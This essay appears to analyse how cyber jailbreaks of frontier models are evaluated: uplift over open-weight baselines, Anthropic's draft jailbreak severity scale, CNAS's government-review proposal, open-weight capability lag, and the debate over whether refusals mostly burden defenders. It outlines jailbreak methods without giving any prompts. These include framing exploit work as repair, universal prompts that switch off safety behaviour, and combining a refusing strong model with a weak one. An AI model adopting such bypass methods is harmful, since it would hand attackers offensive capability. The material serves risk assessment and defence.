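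To estimate uplift, evaluators also need to know what attackers can do without the model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a July study, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Suppose these scores captured everything that matters and Kimi K3 was the attackers' best alternative. Someone who bypassed a US model's safeguards but could only get it to score 30% would gain nothing, because Kimi K3 scored slightly higher. Someone who got it to score 70% would gain almost 38 percentage points. A screenshot of the model answering a forbidden question could look the same in both cases.

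*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) drew attention to jailbreaks that end a refusal without producing useful help, and introduced a test that grades the answer as well as recording whether the model refused. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more detailed method, which divides an answer into steps and checks whether each step is correct and relevant and whether the order makes sense. An AI judge then scores from 0 to 1 whether someone could follow the procedure successfully. A score of 0.5 means that some steps are right but the gaps are too large for the procedure to work reliably. Even a score of 1 would not establish uplift, because a correct procedure copied from a public manual would also earn it.

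### How release decisions credit safeguards

Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 to the public depended on the model's safeguards as well as its abilities. A developer can set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer.

Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against biological, chemical and other weapons is a real example. The report describes who might misuse the model and how, lists the safeguards, presents results from red-teaming and automated tests, and argues that together the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic included its ability to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, so the argument can still hold after someone discovers one. It also explained how it would keep checking whether the main points still held. The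 report does not cover cybersecurity, where a similar argument would be harder to make because developers want to allow so many of the requests.

Other companies have used the same logic. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity could be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Under both frameworks, a model whose abilities pass a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and whether the company may release it depends on evidence about those safeguards.

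Evidence that a safeguard works can go out of date much faster than evidence about a model's abilities, because a newly published bypass may defeat the safeguard while the model can still write exploits. Developers therefore need to reconsider a release decision when new bypasses appear, and they need a way to tell which ones matter.

People judging cyber risk can't wait for a model without bypasses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show that anyone can find a successful prompt quickly, so it is compatible with safeguards that take thousands of hours to defeat.

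### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step were fourfold, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

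An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or saves experts much time, with severe consequences if misused | Attackers can already get the same help from other tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on only one vulnerability, which scores 0 |
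| Ease of weaponization | The technique works within a try or two and the model does most of the work | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which scores 0 |

Capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity, which is separate from the skill at using language models that determines ease of weaponization. A jailbreak could help security experts enormously and still require an unusually skilled prompter. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports a hundred flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those five.

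A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which evaluators may use their judgement to raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with other known jailbreaks made it much more dangerous.

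*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

The severity level is also supposed to determine how quickly a developer responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

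### Applying the scale to Log4Shell and Amazon's finding

Anthropic's Log4Shell examples show how the zero-gain rule works. If the jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain is well above zero, so the evaluator then scores the other axes. If a present-day model finds it, the gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first attempt.

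On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 belongs at the same level, because weaker models found the same flaws and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code. This implies a capability gain of zero. The finding might have scored fairly high on the other axes, but those scores don't affect the level if the capability gain is zero. The bypass presented the task as ordinary repair work, which does not seem to take much skill. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials had received reports that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, which suggests that a bypass was not very hard to find.

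The level would rise if the same bypass got Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss, or to link several flaws into a working attack. Anthropic's comparison cannot rule this out, because the code in Amazon's test contained only documented or planted flaws. Speed could also matter, since according to Mitchell a technique can count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires. If Fable 5 found the flaws in minutes and weaker models needed days, the capability gain might be above zero even though they all eventually succeeded.

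Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to score the output they have been shown or everything the technique could produce. Amazon's output appears to have given attackers nothing they didn't already have, but its technique might have produced something more useful to them. A company that scored the output and a government that scored the technique could both follow the draft and assign different levels. Much of the June dispute was a disagreement about which of the two to judge.

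### Where the scale could mislead

Comparing a jailbreak with the help already available elsewhere is a sensible way for a developer to decide how urgently to fix it. But as other models improve, the same jailbreak drops to a lower CJS level without becoming less harmful. A fall in CJS levels across the industry could mean that safeguards had improved, or that dangerous help had become easy to get everywhere.

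The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and someone publishes a jailbreak for each. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as a tool attackers already have, both can report zero capability gain, even though attackers had neither model a week earlier. One way to avoid this would be to count only the help attackers can get without a bypass. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 largely meets that standard, because Anthropic said other public models would find Amazon's flaws without a bypass.

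Narrow jailbreaks present another difficulty, because the scale rates them one at a time. In an invented example, each narrow jailbreak unblocks a random 5% of the tasks that attackers care about. The share that n of them unblock together is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Twenty such jailbreaks would cover 64% of the tasks and sixty would cover 95%, nearly as much as a universal jailbreak. Each would still get a low score for breadth. Real jailbreaks overlap more than this, since many exploit the same weakness, and developers fix some before others appear. Anthropic's draft allows evaluators to raise the level when jailbreaks are worse in combination, but someone has to track all the open ones and notice which are worse together, which is harder if different companies hold the reports.

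Adding the scores can also hide differences. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere gets the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first gives an attacker expert-level help with a single flaw through a method almost nobody knows, while the second is mediocre and has modest reach. Evaluators can correct this by raising the level of the first, but two evaluators may not make the same correction.

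Resilient Cyber objects to companies owning a scale that rates their own products, and suggests moving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping Anthropic with the draft, but they also sell AI models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The rule against lowering a level limits a developer's ability to play down a finding. But it doesn't help at the first step, where the developer judges the capability gain and can end the scoring by setting it to zero. That judgement needs an outside check more than any other part of the scale, and outsiders could do this by running the same task on other models.

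CNAS proposes that the government run the process instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it, test it on other companies' models and then assess four things. Universality is how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended autonomous task. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, given what is already available. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the method.

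Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although depth matters a great deal for cyberattacks. CNAS notes that AISI developed a jailbreak for single answers from Fable 5 within hours and extended it to multi-step agentic tasks within days. A government process would remove the developer's conflict of interest but introduce others. The National Security Agency conducts its own hacking operations, and in June the administration was in a legal dispute with the company whose model it was judging.

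A single CJS level also can't reflect how a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The companies that deploy a model would have to assess that difference themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most would not. CVSS scores have a similar limit. Resilient Cyber notes that they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its deadlines for federal repairs on them.

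### Why chemistry is a poor guide to cyber risk

The usual example in discussions of safeguards is a chemical compound, but someone who gets a forbidden answer about chemistry still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to cause harm, and a supplier may notice the purchases. Each failed attempt uses up materials and may injure the person making it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, though it concerned biology, found that novices with access to models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without access.

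A wrong first answer is a weaker barrier in cybersecurity than in chemistry, because a person or an AI agent can run code at once, read the error message and try again. If a novice has to correct 20 mistakes before something works, this takes more than four months in a laboratory at a week per attempt, but under two hours on a computer at five minutes per attempt. The model can also do much of the debugging.

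Working code is only part of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a Firefox exploit that steals files from anyone who visits a particular website. The attacker still has to set up the site and get victims to visit it. Records of real attacks suggest that skill also matters at these later stages.

Cybersecurity also differs from most areas of AI safety in who asks for dangerous details. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing by default does little harm in most areas, because few of the people who want such details have a good reason to need them, but that in cybersecurity the people asking are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. The contrast is weaker for ordinary science questions, as Fable 5's blocks on school biology showed, but it holds for the most dangerous details. A model that refuses to explain how to make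 a chemical weapon inconveniences few people, while one that refuses to look for flaws in a program affects nearly everyone who maintains software.

Defenders can also use the same cyber help to find a flaw and write the repair, and an update can then protect millions of computers. Chemical harm is harder to reverse because there is no equivalent fix for people exposed to a toxic chemical. This justifies stricter filters for chemistry even if an attack is less likely to succeed. The need for materials does not make a chemical attack implausible. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

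When someone bypasses a chemistry safeguard, evaluators should ask whether that person could turn the answer into something physical. If the bypassed safeguard is a cyber one, evaluators can often run the output in an isolated system to see what it does, then check whether a freely available model produces the same thing.

### What attackers can get from open-weight models

Open-weight models matter most in that comparison because nobody needs a jailbreak to use them for an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

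Researchers usually express the difference in ability as a lag, meaning how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In July, AISI had found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks and just under seven months behind on its ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

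The lag may be longer in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months across all subjects for the first part of 2026. That figure and the cybersecurity figure come from different months and models, so the comparison is rough.

Open-weight models can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against 76.2%, even though most estimates put the models about half a year apart. One reason is that the frontier moved unusually fast. AISI says Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested in April, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. The open-weight models that follow can make equally large jumps available to everyone.

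Moonshot's newest open-weight model has since matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that open-weight models' lag behind the leading closed models had stayed roughly the same, while the ability available to everyone had risen. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, that Kimi refused nothing as released, and that a successful attack cost about $42.

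Mythos 5 is also the model underneath Fable 5, so the baseline for judging a Fable 5 jailbreak has changed. In June, a universal jailbreak could have given attackers abilities that no open-weight model had. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the same jailbreak would now add much less on tasks like those in AISI's ranges. It could still add a lot on other tasks, since the ranges are a small sample of three simulated networks. On this evidence, restricting access to Mythos 5's full abilities kept them from the general public for about five months.

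### Whether the delay is worth its cost

AISI regards the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards, and those repairs still protect systems after the lag ends. But defenders have to use the time, and repairs can themselves help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

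Others conclude from the same facts that safeguards mostly burden defenders. Oathout and colleagues write that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to explain a basic security tool, since the developer loses help and the attacker moves to a more permissive model. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* discusses a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users. Refusals can also push attackers from services that monitor accounts to models that run where no developer can observe them.

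Lambert questions how much harm the delay prevents. He first argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, because GLM-5.3 later reached a similar level and little public evidence of disaster followed in the first month. He expected more incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. In October, a wave of critical software flaws emerged, along with reports that emergency cyber teams were under strain. Lambert largely kept his position, but said that he was nervous about it, that he was not a cyber expert, and that "fine" might be the wrong word. A month without a disaster is weak evidence, because attackers need time to adopt a model and victims need time to discover a break-in.

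The length of the lag can't settle this argument. Suppose that a safeguard keeps an ability from attackers for L months, and that in each month it prevents harm worth H and costs defenders D in lost work:

net benefit = L × (H − D)

A longer delay is better if H is larger than D, but increases the loss if D is larger. People who think safeguards provide valuable time and people who think they burden defenders can both accept Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, because they disagree about H and D. Nobody has published good estimates of either.

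The answer probably also depends on the task. If an open-weight model already does a task well, H is close to zero and blocking the task on a closed model mainly hurts defenders. If only the best closed models can do it, H may be large. Developers should therefore relax their filters for tasks that open-weight models already do well and keep them for the rest, as Anthropic did when it allowed all users of Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. Vetted access reduces D by letting some defenders past the filters, so it strengthens the case for temporarily blocking everyone else.

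### Attackers who combine models

These comparisons treat open-weight and closed models as alternatives, but an attacker can use both together. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a strong model that almost always refused harmful requests raised a weak model's success rate from 2% to 43%. Testing the two models separately would not have shown this increase.

As open-weight models improve, the closed model's contribution may shrink or grow. A more capable open-weight model needs less help, but it may also be better at splitting a task and combining the answers, and so gain more from the closed model. Evaluators cannot assume that either effect will be larger.

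Evaluators could measure a closed model's contribution by testing the best open-weight model on simulated attacks, first alone and then with access to the closed model under its normal safeguards. If the success rate rose from 30% to 33%, the closed model would add little by this route. If it rose from 30% to 60%, the closed model would have doubled the attacker's success rate, even if every answer it gave looked harmless. Evaluators would need to repeat the test whenever a stronger open-weight model came out, because the closed model's contribution could change even if the closed model stayed the same.
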